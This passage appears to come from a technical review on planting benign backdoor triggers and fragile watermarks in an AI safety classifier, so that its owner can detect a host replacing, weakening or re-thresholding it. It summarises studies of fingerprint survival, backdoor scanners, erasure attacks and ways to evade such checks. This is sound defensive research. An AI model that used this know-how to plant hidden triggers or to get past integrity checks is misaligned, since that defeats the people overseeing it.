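The table compares percentage scores before and after training for Instructional Fingerprinting and two more ambitious schemes. SafeTrigger uses a secret prompt to keep a model refusing harmful requests after customers have fine-tuned it. SudoLM withholds some of a model's knowledge from anyone who lacks a key, and its scores are for the version that protects facts about particular people.

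| Test | Fingerprinting | SafeTrigger | SudoLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.8 → 42.5 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 41.8 → 38.1 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 76.4 → 77.4 | 74.4 → 73.7 | 76.3 → 64.1 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 13.9 → 17.2 | 24.0 → 18.4 | 13.5 → 6.1 |

Fingerprinting lowered the model's score by at most 0.3 points on any of ten benchmarks and did not change its score for open-ended conversation. Li and Kim attribute this small effect to the simplicity of the task. A fingerprinted model memorises a few pairs, while SudoLM has to detect whether a question concerns protected knowledge and then whether the key is present.

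A guard's triggers are also memorised pairs, which is encouraging. But a general-purpose model almost never outputs "hedgehog" in Japanese, whereas a guard routinely outputs "unsafe". Training that makes this label more likely for 20 strings could make it slightly more likely for others. The owner should therefore measure the guard's miss rate and false-block rate before and after planting the triggers. Ruling out a small increase takes a large sample. If 3,000 harmless requests that passed before all pass again, the retrained guard could still be blocking up to 0.1% of such requests.

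### Responses to the wrong input

The fingerprinted model's weak point was robustness, which Li and Kim tested by sending it inputs with none of the eight triggers and counting how often the hedgehog word appeared.

| Input | Prompts | Misactivation |
|---|---|---|
| An empty prompt, leaving the model to write freely | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Unrelated text in the trigger's template or a similar one | 112 of each | 47.3% and 50.9% |
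| A new random string in the trigger's template or a similar one | 8 of each | 100% |

The last row is based on only eight attempts, all of them misactivations, so the true rate could be as low as 69%. Even so, the model had clearly learned to respond more to the template than to the secret strings. Li and Kim looked at which parts of the input the model drew on most in its final layers. In the few cases they examined, it concentrated on the first template word after the string, whether the string was right or wrong. This fits the high rates in the table.

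Xu and colleagues had found much less misactivation. In their test with an empty prompt, the secret word appeared once in 2,000 attempts with Llama 2 7B, or 0.05%, and never with three other models. Li and Kim's 0.7% is 14 times as high. Differences in the two teams' mixtures of training examples may account for some of the gap. Li and Kim suspected that longer training increases misactivation, since the rate rose to 0.9% when they went through the examples eight times instead of three. That is only about four more replies in 2,000 attempts, so chance could explain it.

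Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of model matters. They fine-tuned their models further and then tested them on strings similar to the triggers. Two Llama 2 models gave the secret reply to 19.6% and 35.7% of these strings after training on one dataset, while Mistral 7B and Amber 7B never did. None of the models gave the reply to ordinary inputs.

These figures indicate what a guard's owner should look for, although none of them is the false-positive rate of a safety classifier. No guard has to answer an empty prompt, for example. If a guard wrongly flagged an extra 0.7% of all harmless requests, a service that receives a million of them a day would block 7,000 more. The errors would more likely fall on text that resembles the triggers, so the number of extra blocks would depend on how common such text is. If 0.5% of harmless requests contained a string of the same general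 form and the guard wrongly flagged half of these, it would block 2,500 more per million harmless requests.

Those 2,500 blocks would fall unevenly on customers. Programmers paste passwords, file hashes and encoded data into their requests, much of which looks like random characters. A guard trained on triggers like those of Xu and colleagues might flag genuine Chinese or Japanese text. An owner should choose strings unlike anything customers send and include many near misses in the training data. Testing the guard on fresh near misses before the handover will show whether these steps were enough.

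### Whether to plant hidden behaviour at all

*Backdoor4Good* presents triggers as a "controllable and auditable" interface through which an owner can switch on a chosen behaviour and check that it is there. Li and Kim want developers to call such mechanisms "secret alignment", a neutral term, instead of "positive backdoors". They would treat any protective claim as insecure until someone has tested it on all six properties. They also describe two more sceptical positions. Some people think nobody should legitimise backdoors for any purpose, and others would leave protection to cryptography and system controls.

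Both papers treat the mechanism itself as neutral. Those who reject all backdoors worry that a company that accepts hidden behaviour in its models for good reasons may make malicious versions easier to create or excuse. An owner can reduce this risk by announcing how many triggers a guard contains and that they only ever cause harmless text to be flagged, while keeping the strings secret.

The papers' results on whether the response appears only when it should are compatible. They seem to disagree because the papers tested different kinds of prompts. *Backdoor4Good* used ordinary prompts without triggers, and its models almost never gave the response to them. Li and Kim wrote most of their trigger-free prompts to resemble the triggers. A guard will receive both kinds of text, so its owner needs both tests.

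Some triggers are easier to audit than others. *Backdoor4Good* recommends triggers with a plain meaning, such as a tag that reads "Safety Mode", which anyone who knows the tag can try. A trigger for tamper evidence has to stay secret, so only people with the list of triggers can audit it. Outsiders also need a way to find out whether a model contains undeclared triggers. *Backdoor4Good* lists tools for this as future research, so its claim about auditing is only partly supported so far.

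Li and Kim have the stronger case on the burden of proof. Their own tests show why it is risky to accept a good benchmark result as sufficient, as some developers would. A fingerprint that worked every time also went off on inputs that nobody had tried before. Their standard is easy enough to meet for a guard's owner, who can plant triggers in minutes and start again if the result is poor. Mistakes are also less serious in a test than in a lock. When Li and Kim attacked the version of SudoLM that protects medical knowledge, they got past the lock 46% of the time. If a guard's trigger fails, the verifier investigates a false alarm or misses a swap that it would also have missed without triggers. The danger is that a team trusts the test too much and gives up other checks.

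Advocates of cryptography are right that it can give firmer evidence about tampering, and Li and Kim do not dispute this. They see triggers as an additional layer that adds little overhead. Whether a verifier needs that layer depends mainly on their access to the guard. Someone who can only send text to a hosted guard has no file to hash, and cannot get a signed statement from the hardware unless the host provides one. If the host provides one, the case for putting hidden behaviour in the guard is weaker.

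### When a scanner finds the owner's trigger

Companies that download models have good reason to scan them for backdoors, and a scanner may be unable to distinguish a benign trigger from a malicious one. *ToxScreen* tests such scanners on about 800 backdoored models. In its most successful method, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked, but the test favoured the scanner because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates.

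They planted only harmful behaviours, so their results do not show how a scanner would treat a benign trigger. A scanner that searched only for inputs that make harmful text look safe would probably miss a string that makes a guard flag gibberish. One that searched for anything that abruptly changes the label might report the string as a suspected attack.

An honest host could then refuse to run the guard, or try to clean it. *Backdoor4Good* mentions CROW, a defence that neutralises backdoors through further training without knowing the trigger. A host that used it might erase the owner's triggers and fail the next test, even though it had only tried to make the guard safer. The owner can prevent this by telling the host that the triggers exist. But the host may then assume that any backdoor it finds belongs to the owner, even one planted by an attacker. To check, the host has to send the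 suspicious string to someone who can compare it with the list.

### Who keeps the list

Someone who has the list of triggers could also use it to tamper with the model. In the basic scheme from Adi and colleagues, a dishonest verifier who has seen the triggers could retrain the model on them, so the scheme needs an honest third party, such as a judge. Xu and colleagues suggest a central registry for fingerprints. Li and Kim object that a registry could leak, and in their tests someone with the leaked pairs could remove the fingerprint completely.

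An owner may also need to prove that the list is genuine, for instance if a host claims that the owner made up the strings after the dispute began. Adi and colleagues solve this with a cryptographic commitment. Before handing over the model, the owner publishes a value computed from the triggers, their labels and some random numbers. Nobody can work out the list from that value, and the owner cannot later produce a different list that matches it.

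Using a trigger also makes it less secret. Li and Kim note that a fingerprint shown in court is no longer secret, so the owner has to plant a new one. A guard's verifier has the same problem with every probe. Adi and colleagues propose planting several sets of triggers and revealing one at a time, but planting too many reduces the model's accuracy.

The owner could also divide the strings between its own security team and an outside auditor, so that a leak from one would not spoil the other's test. This works only if knowing some of the triggers reveals nothing about the rest, which is why Adi and colleagues chose their images and labels at random. Li and Kim's fingerprint would not meet this requirement, because their model responded to new strings in the same template, and anyone who had seen one probe could have written another that worked.

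## Triggers that survive changes and triggers that break

The 20 strings in the hosted guard are persistent triggers, which the owner wants to keep working after someone compresses or fine-tunes the model. If nearly all of them fail while the guard is still connected, a different model is probably answering. A fragile trigger is a trigger or test input whose answer should change when the weights change even slightly. If fragile triggers get new answers while the persistent triggers still work, someone has probably modified the owner's model without replacing it.

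Ownership fingerprints have to survive changes to the model, because a thief will try to erase them. But a trigger that survives a change can't alert the owner of a safety classifier to it. Fragile watermarks are designed to break when the model changes. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) dates the first ones to 2019, when researchers wanted to know whether a cloud host had altered a model.

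### What a surviving trigger leaves open

A guard can get worse at catching harmful text and still give the expected output for every trigger. Suppose the guard missed 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests at the handover. The table gives an invented example for each combination of trigger result and the guard's actual condition.

| Trigger result | Guard still misses about 10 in 1,000 | Guard now misses about 130 in 1,000 |
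|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 flagged | The host changed nothing, or compressed the guard without harming it. The pass is correct. | The host fine-tuned the guard to block fewer customers, and the strings survived. The pass is misleading. |
| 1 of 20 flagged | The host installed another company's guard, which is just as good. The alarm is right about the swap, but users are no less safe. | The host installed a small, cheap guard. The alarm is right, and 120 more harmful requests in every 1,000 get through. |

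A modified guard can easily pass the trigger check and wrongly appear unchanged. Fine-tuning on borderline chemistry questions, for example, changes how the guard judges chemistry, but nothing in that data relates to the meaningless string used as the trigger.

A full score reassures the owner more when triggers are less likely to survive the damage. A trigger that survived every change would be ideal for proving ownership but couldn't help detect this kind of damage. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has weakened the guard, and an intact guard answers each trigger correctly 99% of the time. If each trigger also has a 99% chance of surviving the weakening, a score of 20 out of 20 leaves the owner's estimate at 10%. If the chance of survival is 90%, the estimate falls to 1.6%, and if it is 50%, to about 1 in 8 million. These figures treat the 20 results as independent.

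The triggers also keep working when the threshold moves, but for a different reason. No weights change, so the scores stay the same, and the guard flags a string that scores 0.99 whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.9. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful requests, 10 score below 0.5 and 120 score between 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the number of missed requests from 10 to 130, but the guard still flags all 20 triggers.

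The owner could catch this with harmless strings whose scores lie in between. The guard used to flag strings that score 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. All four would pass at a threshold of 0.9, but only the first two would pass at 0.7, so the pattern also shows roughly where the threshold is now.

### Inputs that magnify a change in the weights

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, introduced fragile inputs for customers who upload an image classifier to a cloud service and can then only send it images. They call the inputs sensitive samples. Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the model's output for input *x* with weights *W*, and let Δ*w* be a small change to the weights. The output then changes by approximately

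(∂*f*/∂*W*) · Δ*w*

The customer cannot know Δ*w* in advance, but can choose *x* to make the gradient ∂*f*/∂*W* large. In a model with one weight and the output *wx*, the gradient is *x*. Changing *w* by 0.01 moves the output by 0.01 when *x* is 1 and by 0.2 when *x* is 20, so the larger input is the better detector. For a real network, He and colleagues define an input's sensitivity as the sum of the squares of all these gradients. They make a set of sensitive samples as follows:

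1. Start from an ordinary image and compute its sensitivity.
2. Adjust the pixels in small steps that increase the sensitivity, stopping after 1,000 steps or when the image no longer looks like the original.
3. Repeat this until there are 100 candidates.
4. Choose a few that between them activate as many of the network's neurons as possible.
5. Record the correct model's answers to these images.

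The fourth step is necessary because when a neuron outputs zero, a small change to its outgoing weights doesn't affect the model's output. In a face-recognition model, ten images together activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons that the researchers wanted to cover.

The table gives the chance that at least one image received a new label after each modification.

| Image classifier | Modification | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images |
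|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (VGG-Face) | Hidden trigger that causes a false identification | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Weights stored in 8 bits instead of 32 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary images detected the first traffic-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned its top three labels instead of one, a single sensitive image detected all four modifications every time. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot provide the extra labels.

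### Inputs next to the decision boundary

A large gradient does not guarantee a new label. If a change to the weights lowers a string's score from 0.98 to 0.80 and the threshold is 0.5, a verifier who sees only labels will notice nothing. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) therefore looked for inputs close to the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. They call these inputs markers, and judge a set by the number of markers in it and by its sensitivity, the probability that at least one marker changes label after tampering. Reaching 99% sensitivity takes 7 independent markers if each has a 50% chance of changing, and 459 if each has a 1% chance.

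The researchers tried three ways of finding markers for small networks that read handwritten digits. The first added a little random noise to every weight and kept the test images whose labels changed. The second generated images of random black and white pixels, far from anything in the training data. The third, which was the most effective on average, nudged ordinary images just across the decision boundary with a technique attackers use to fool classifiers.

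The researchers then quantized the networks, set their small weights to zero, fine-tuned them on 300 images, or planted an ownership watermark. Each modification changed the labels of fewer than 2% of ordinary test images. Zeroing the small weights changed the labels of up to 79% of the nudged images, and watermarking changed up to 86%. On five larger image models, the markers chosen with random noise changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary images.

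Some changes escaped both kinds of test. When Le Merrer and Trédan removed only the smallest weights from one network, its accuracy on 10,000 test images stayed the same. With a slightly higher cut-off, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, but none of the 100 markers changed. A loss that small would matter little in a safety classifier unless the new errors affected the requests an attacker wanted to send.

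*Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) moved images to a classifier's decision boundary by altering them until the classifier gave nearly equal probabilities to every class. Across four datasets, ordinary fine-tuning changed the classifier's answers on 53% to 89% of these images, but on at most about 6% of unaltered ones.

An input on one side of the boundary changes label only if the boundary moves past it, and the owner cannot predict which way the boundary will move. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) solved this with pairs of samples. They moved an image towards the boundary in tiny steps and saved the versions just before and just after the label changed. Whichever way the boundary then moves, one of the two should change label. After the researchers planted a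 backdoor in three image classifiers, 99.6%, 92.6% and 99.2% of their 150 pairs revealed it, compared with 86%, 75% and 48% of pairs made with the best earlier methods. Pairing brought no significant improvement for 8-bit quantization.

All these methods search for fragile inputs without changing the model. An owner can instead train a fragile watermark into the model. Gao and colleagues' survey describes one version that retrains a classifier in two stages to place chosen samples at its decision boundary, and lists a loss of accuracy as its main weakness. That loss would be especially unwelcome in a guard, because the requests near its boundary include the hard cases where correct classification matters most. Searching the finished guard for fragile inputs therefore seems better.

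The early detection rates were probably optimistic. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on nine combinations of image model and dataset, with 30 modified models for each combination. On average, a modification changed the labels of 13% of He and colleagues' sensitive samples, 7% of ordinary images and 49% of samples from the best method. If those averages applied to every modification, a verifier would need 22 sensitive samples, 41 ordinary images or 5 samples from the best method for a 95% chance of detection.

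The best method was *SDBF*, which looks for inputs that are close to the decision boundary and whose output responds strongly to changes in the weights. *SDBF* (2025) argues that boundary-based methods clearly outperform those based only on gradients when the service returns just a label. Hoque and colleagues' figures support this, but they also found that sensitive inputs tend to be easier for a dishonest host to recognise.

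### Fragile prompts for language models

Chatbots choose each word partly at random, so an untouched model can give different answers to the same prompt. Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, adapt fragile inputs to this randomness. Both tested the same five general-purpose models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce unusually large activations in the layer before the output. It uses these activations as a substitute for the gradients, which take more compute. For each prompt, the owner records the 50 most likely first tokens of the reply. The verifier sends the prompt once and raises an alarm if the reply begins with any other token.

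In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) look for prompts that the original model nearly always answers the same way, but whose answers become more or less certain when the weights change. The verifier sends each prompt up to 100 times. It raises an alarm if an unexpected token appears too early, or if a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) could not explain the pattern of frequencies.

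The table gives the range of detection rates across the five models.

| Modification | One reply per prompt: 1 prompt | 5 prompts | Up to 100 replies per prompt: 1 prompt | 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 56–80% | 99.8–100% | 32–64% | 97.8–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 99.2–100% | 38–82% | 97.0–99.99% |
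| 4-bit quantization | 56–81% | 99.6–100% | 62–86% | over 99.9% |

The results for five prompts need some caution, and those for single prompts are a safer basis for planning. On one small model, a single *RESF* prompt detected LoRA fine-tuning 38% of the time. If any one failure raises an alarm, as in *ESF*, five independent prompts would detect it about 91% of the time (1 − 0.62^5), but the published figure is 98.8%. The same rule should make false alarms more common with five prompts than with one. Yet Bai and colleagues report that false alarms fell from 11.2% with one prompt to 2.8% with five when an untouched model sampled more randomly than the owner had allowed for.

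Neither team tested a guard model, and neither alarm rule would work on one without changes. Llama Guard's two verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", would almost certainly both be among the 50 recorded tokens, so the *ESF* rule would not raise an alarm even if the verdict reversed. The *RESF* rule depends on variation between replies, but a guard that compares a score with a fixed threshold will normally return the same label all 100 times. An owner could still use either search method to find candidate strings, then record the expected label for each and check whether the guard returns a different one, as the image researchers do. The published detection rates would not apply to that test.

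It is also harder to get close to the boundary with text than with images, because a pixel can be made very slightly brighter, while replacing a single token may change a guard's score a lot. The owner would probably have to score many strings and keep those that land near the threshold.

### Noise, compression, updates and one-bit answers

Le Merrer and Trédan, and He and colleagues, rule out false alarms by assuming that an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same input. That is doubtful for inputs at the boundary. Processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding, so a string that scores 0.5001 on one machine might score 0.4999 on another. Gao and colleagues tested pairs of images at the boundary. On two of their classifiers, about three quarters of the pairs reacted to fine-tuning with a learning rate of one billionth, which didn't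 change the classification of any ordinary image. Weight changes that small can be close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, so the same pairs might also react to new hardware.

The owner can reduce this problem by running the candidate strings on every type of machine the host uses and discarding those whose labels vary. As with persistent triggers, the alarm should tolerate a few changes. Suppose the verifier has 30 fragile strings, and each string's label has a 2% chance of changing because of noise. If the alarm goes off at four changes, daily tests of an honest host would set it off about once a year. It would almost always catch a modification that changed 49% of the labels, but only about 56% of the time catch one that changed 13%.

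Authorised quantization causes a different kind of false alarm. Fragile inputs are supposed to detect compression, so a host with permission to store the guard in 8 bits would fail the test immediately. The simplest remedy is for the owner to quantize the guard first and choose the fragile inputs on that version. Gao and colleagues' survey also mentions semi-fragile watermarks, designed to tolerate operations such as pruning (removing some of the weights) but react to backdoors. The right balance is hard to set because it varies from case to case.

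A weekly authorised update makes every recorded answer unreliable. He et al. acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish an update from an attack, so the owner has to generate new samples after each update. This may fit within a week if the set is small. Bai et al. needed about five minutes on two data-centre processors to make one prompt for Llama 3 8B, so 30 prompts would take two and a half hours. But they started with 2,500 candidates per model and kept the best 500. Making that many candidates one at a time would take almost nine days. Persistent triggers are more convenient here because the owner can keep using the ones that survive the update.

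Each fragile input detects fewer changes when a filter returns only one bit. If an image classifier rates ten classes equally likely for an input, almost any change to the weights will change the top class. In a filter with two labels, a string just above the threshold changes label only if its score falls. If scores are equally likely to rise or fall, one string detects a change at most about half the time, and five independent strings detect it at most about 97% of the time.

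If a modification makes the guard more lenient in general, the strings' answers will not change independently. Strings just above the threshold would tend to become "safe" together, while those just below it would stay "safe". The owner should therefore choose half the strings from each side of the threshold. The direction of the changes is also a clue to the cause, because a raised threshold can only turn "unsafe" answers into "safe" ones, whereas changed weights will often shift answers in both directions.

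### Combining triggers, fragile strings and harmful prompts

A reasonable test of the hosted guard would combine 20 persistent triggers, 30 fragile strings, and a hidden set of 300 harmful and 300 harmless real prompts. The harmless prompts would show whether the guard had started to block too much.

The owner should plant the persistent triggers first, then complete any quantization, and only then search for fragile strings. The last step is to measure how the finished guard performs on the harmful and harmless prompts. The order matters because planting a trigger changes the weights, and Le Merrer and Trédan's markers reacted strongly to the watermarking of a network.

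The table uses invented counts to show how a verifier might read the results. In this example, the guard missed 3 of the 300 harmful prompts at the handover.

| Triggers flagged | Fragile answers changed | Harmful prompts missed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 300 | No sign of a change |
| 20 of 20 | 14 of 30, in both directions | 3 of 300 | A modified copy that still works, such as a compressed one |
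| 20 of 20 | 14 of 30, in both directions | 40 of 300 | A modified copy that has become worse |
| 20 of 20 | 15 of 30, all from "unsafe" to "safe" | 40 of 300 | A raised threshold |
| 1 of 20 | 15 of 30, in both directions | 3 of 300 | Another guard of similar quality |
| 0 of 20 | 15 of 30, all from "unsafe" to "safe" | 300 of 300 | No guard connected |

Real results will be less clear. For example, if the host diverts a tenth of the traffic to another guard, only a couple of triggers and one or two fragile strings might fail.

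The harmful prompts are the most important ones to keep, because only they measure the loss of protection. If the test uses 300 of them and raises an alarm at eight misses, a guard that still misses 1% would set off a false alarm in about 1% of tests. A guard that had deteriorated to missing 5% would set off the alarm in about 98% of tests. At Cloudflare's rate for Llama Guard 3 8B, 650 requests of 100 tokens each would cost only about three cents.

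The main argument for fragile inputs is that they detect tampering with fewer requests, which matters less when it is easy to send many. They are still useful for detecting changes designed to leave ordinary behaviour alone. If an attacker trains the guard to pass any text that contains a secret phrase, the guard may still catch all 300 harmful prompts. After a similar attack on Gao and colleagues' image classifiers, at most 3.2% of ordinary images changed label, compared with at least 92.6% of the fragile pairs. Fragile strings might also expose such a backdoor in a guard, but this needs testing.

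Persistent triggers are useful in fewer cases. An unrelated guard would disagree with the original on roughly half of the fragile strings, so the owner could detect a swap with those strings alone. But the owner could not tell from them whether the host had replaced the guard or heavily modified it, and the strings would be out of date after each authorised update. An owner who needs to know which model is running, perhaps because a contract specifies it, should plant persistent triggers. An owner who only cares whether harmful requests are getting through could do without them.

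## How long triggers last under fine-tuning and retraining

An owner who uses persistent triggers needs to know how many of the 20 strings should still work after each kind of change. If compression usually disables one string, a count of 19 is normal, while a count of 5 suggests a different model. Researchers plant triggers in a model, change the model, and measure the survival rate, which is the share of triggers that still produce the trained response. Most of these experiments used generative language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, because the researchers wanted to recognise stolen chatbots.

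### Light fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues designed Instructional Fingerprinting to survive ordinary fine-tuning and reported that it did. Li and Kim also found that the eight triggers they planted in Llama 2 7B survived when they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers.

In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (January 2026), Fu, Peng and colleagues tested three kinds of fingerprint, including Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. They planted ten triggers in each of six models, all copies of Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B, and fine-tuned the models on 52,000 Alpaca-style examples. All 60 triggers survived. If triggers fail independently, this makes an average survival rate below 95% unlikely, whereas ten out of ten in a single model is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

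An earlier comparison, *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found less favourable results. It tested the fingerprinted copies of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that Xu's team had released, after tuning each copy on three instruction collections. The triggers worked 52.5% to 91.3% of the time after tuning that changed all the weights, and 32.5% to 100% of the time after tuning with LoRA. For Mistral 7B tuned on Alpaca-style data, one team found 66% survival and the other 100%. Part of the gap may come from how the teams measured survival. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per trigger at a temperature of 1, which lets unlikely words through more often than the 0.7 in Fu and colleagues' settings. A guard with a fixed threshold would not have this sampling noise.

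Wang and colleagues also proposed their own fingerprinting method, FPEdit, which needs no training examples. It calculates a small change to one matrix in each of five or six layers, so that the model answers a phrase such as "TAXONOMIC GENUS" with "CANIS". They planted ten such pairs in each of four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning left 94% to 100% of the pairs intact, and LoRA left 96% to 100%.

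Other teams have not matched those figures. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, found that FPEdit's success rate fell from 97.6% to 50.4% on Llama 3.2 3B, from 80.0% to 33.2% on a version of Mistral 7B, and from 99.6% to 66.2% on Qwen3 8B. They used only 6,000 Alpaca examples, far fewer than Wang and colleagues, but raised the learning rate as high as they could without disrupting training. They also edited different layers. An overlapping team, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, retested FPEdit on Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA and the same Alpaca collection, and recorded a drop from only 89.1% to 84.1%. On this model, FPEdit therefore kept about half of its working triggers in one experiment and 94% in the other.

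Training settings evidently matter as much as the fingerprint. If a host tunes the guard gently, 18 to 20 strings will probably keep working, but a more aggressive run might halve that number.

Cui and colleagues also built the newest of these fingerprints, published in July 2026. It has 132 triggers, each mixing words from less widely used languages. The table gives the share of these triggers that worked on three general-purpose models.

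| Change | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| LoRA tuning on general instructions | 87.8% | 88.2% | 55.4% |
| LoRA tuning on mathematics | 93.8% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 8-bit quantization | 95.2% | 91.6% | 81.5% |
| 4-bit quantization | 94.7% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| Pruning 30% of the weights | 68.1% | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| Pruning 40% of the weights | 17.0% | 18.5% | 9.2% |

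Small differences in these results deserve little weight. One method that Cui and colleagues used for comparison has almost identical scores on all three models, down to the second decimal place, which suggests an error in the data.

### Fine-tuning on a distant task

Unfamiliar training data did more damage to triggers in one set of experiments. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues took four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, each with a trained trigger, and tuned them further on either the Dolly dataset or computer code. The triggers often kept working after tuning on Dolly, but code weakened some of them. The refusal trigger was especially sensitive in certain models. When a trigger weakened, the model usually stopped responding to it and did not start giving the trained response at random. This is convenient for a verifier, who would see fewer triggers flagged but no rise in flagged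 controls.

Tuning on other distant tasks did little harm to triggers. All eight of Li and Kim's triggers survived tuning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. FPEdit kept 96% to 100% of its ten triggers after Wang and colleagues tuned their four models on 69,000 finance examples. Cui and colleagues found that tuning on mathematics did less damage than tuning on general instructions. They suggest that narrow data changes fewer of the weights a fingerprint depends on.

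The position of the trigger may explain the disagreement. *Backdoor4Good* put its triggers in the system prompt and reports that they weakened most when the new data contained strong or competing system instructions. If so, the subject of the data may matter less than whether it changes how the model reads the part of the input that holds the trigger. A guard's triggers are in the text it classifies, so tuning on code might not weaken them. But a guard such as Llama Guard also receives a standing prompt that lists the categories of harm. If a host tuned it to follow a different list, the triggers would appear in a context the guard had not seen when it learned them, and some might stop working.

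### Pruning and quantization

Light pruning rarely removes a trigger. Li and Kim deleted the least important 20% of Llama 2 7B's weights before fine-tuning it, and all eight triggers still worked. When Wang and colleagues pruned up to 15% of the weights, FPEdit's average over four models stayed at 99.5% or higher, and at 20% it fell to 90.0%.

With heavier pruning, it matters which weights are removed. MCEdit, a fingerprint from Li, Yi and colleagues, kept a 90% success rate across its ten triggers on Llama 3.2 3B when a selective method removed 40% of the weights. When Cui and colleagues deleted the smallest 40% of the same model's weights and did no repair training, MCEdit's success rate was 9.9%. Such crude pruning would probably also worsen a guard's ordinary classifications, in which case the hidden set of harmful prompts should reveal the pruning too.

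Quantization usually damages triggers less than further training does. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FPEdit triggers survived 99.8% of the time on average at 8 bits and 99.5% at 4 bits. But on Qwen3 8B, Li, Yi and colleagues found that FPEdit worked 89.4% of the time at 8 bits and only 15.0% at 4 bits, while the better of two versions of MCEdit worked 100% and 91.5% of the time. An owner who has authorised compression should therefore test the trigger strings on the exact compressed copy that the host will run, and drop any that fail.

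Much of MCEdit's durability comes from giving each trigger five answers, any of which counts as a success. On Llama 3.2 3B, one answer made up nearly 40% of the first trigger's successes before 4-bit quantization and none afterwards, but another answer's share rose to more than 40%. Training each trigger towards a single answer lowered the survival rate after 40% pruning from 90.0% to 81.4%. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no alternative answers to accept.

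### Merging and deliberate erasure

Merging combines the weights of two models, usually by some form of averaging, which dilutes anything that only one of them has learned. Wang and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 7B with the chat version of the same model. FPEdit's survival rate was 99% when the chat model made up 20% of the mixture and 58% when it made up 30%. Instructional Fingerprinting's survival rate was 25% in the 30% mixture.

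The results were odder when Fu and colleagues merged their models with clean ones in near-equal shares. All the triggers in Mistral 7B survived. In Qwen2.5 7B, Instructional Fingerprinting disappeared completely in an equal mixture but survived completely at 40:60 and 60:40. Dilution cannot easily explain that pattern, so these results are not a reliable guide for owners.

Li, Yi and colleagues came closest to testing a safety classifier. They planted ten triggers in a chatbot, Qwen3 8B, and merged it with Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard from the same family. With a weight of 1 for the fingerprinted chatbot and 0.2 for the guard, all of the triggers planted with MCEdit worked, as did 64.2% of those planted with FPEdit. With a weight of 0.4 for the guard, the rates fell to 89.4% and 4.0%. But the triggers were planted in the chatbot rather than the guard, and the team did not report whether the merged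 model could still classify anything.

Deliberate erasure removes far more triggers than any routine change, so a trigger that survives routine training may offer no resistance to someone who sets out to remove it. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the 60 triggers in their six models. They also applied MEraser, which trains a model further to break the link between trigger and response. It removed all of the triggers in five models and 90% in the sixth.

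This result is a much bigger problem for the owner of a stolen chatbot than for the owner of a guard. Erasing a chatbot's fingerprint removes the evidence of theft, whereas erasing a guard's triggers makes it score about 0 out of 20 at the next test, which sets off the alarm. A hostile host would therefore rather keep the triggers working.

### Why rare pairs survive

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss on the training examples. If none of the new examples resemble a trigger, fine-tuning should have little direct effect on how the classifier responds to it.

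Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for one pass through Alpaca and measured the gradients on its token embeddings. The average gradient was 0.072 for tokens in plain English triggers and 0.003 for tokens in their mixed-language triggers, about 24 times smaller. For random strings like those of Instructional Fingerprinting, it was 0.0002, roughly 340 times smaller than for plain English.

Rare tokens alone do not ensure that a trigger survives. Wang and colleagues also tested UTF, a fingerprint made from tokens that rarely appeared in a model's original training. After full fine-tuning, all of its triggers worked on Llama 2 7B and none worked on the other three models. Nearly all of FPEdit's plain English phrases survived the same training, even though they contain the kind of token that receives the largest gradients. Choosing rare tokens protects only the weights tied to those tokens.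 The response to a trigger also depends on weights shared across tokens, which make up most of the model and which every training example can change.

Triggers probably also last longer when the response is simpler. SudoLM, whose response depends on two judgements, was less durable than the memorised fingerprint. When Li and Kim fine-tuned the version that guards medical knowledge, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 71.5% with Alpaca and to 86.0% with Dolly. SafeTrigger, which requires one judgement, was more durable. With its secret prompt, harmful requests succeeded 5.5% of the time before further tuning and 7% to 8% afterwards.

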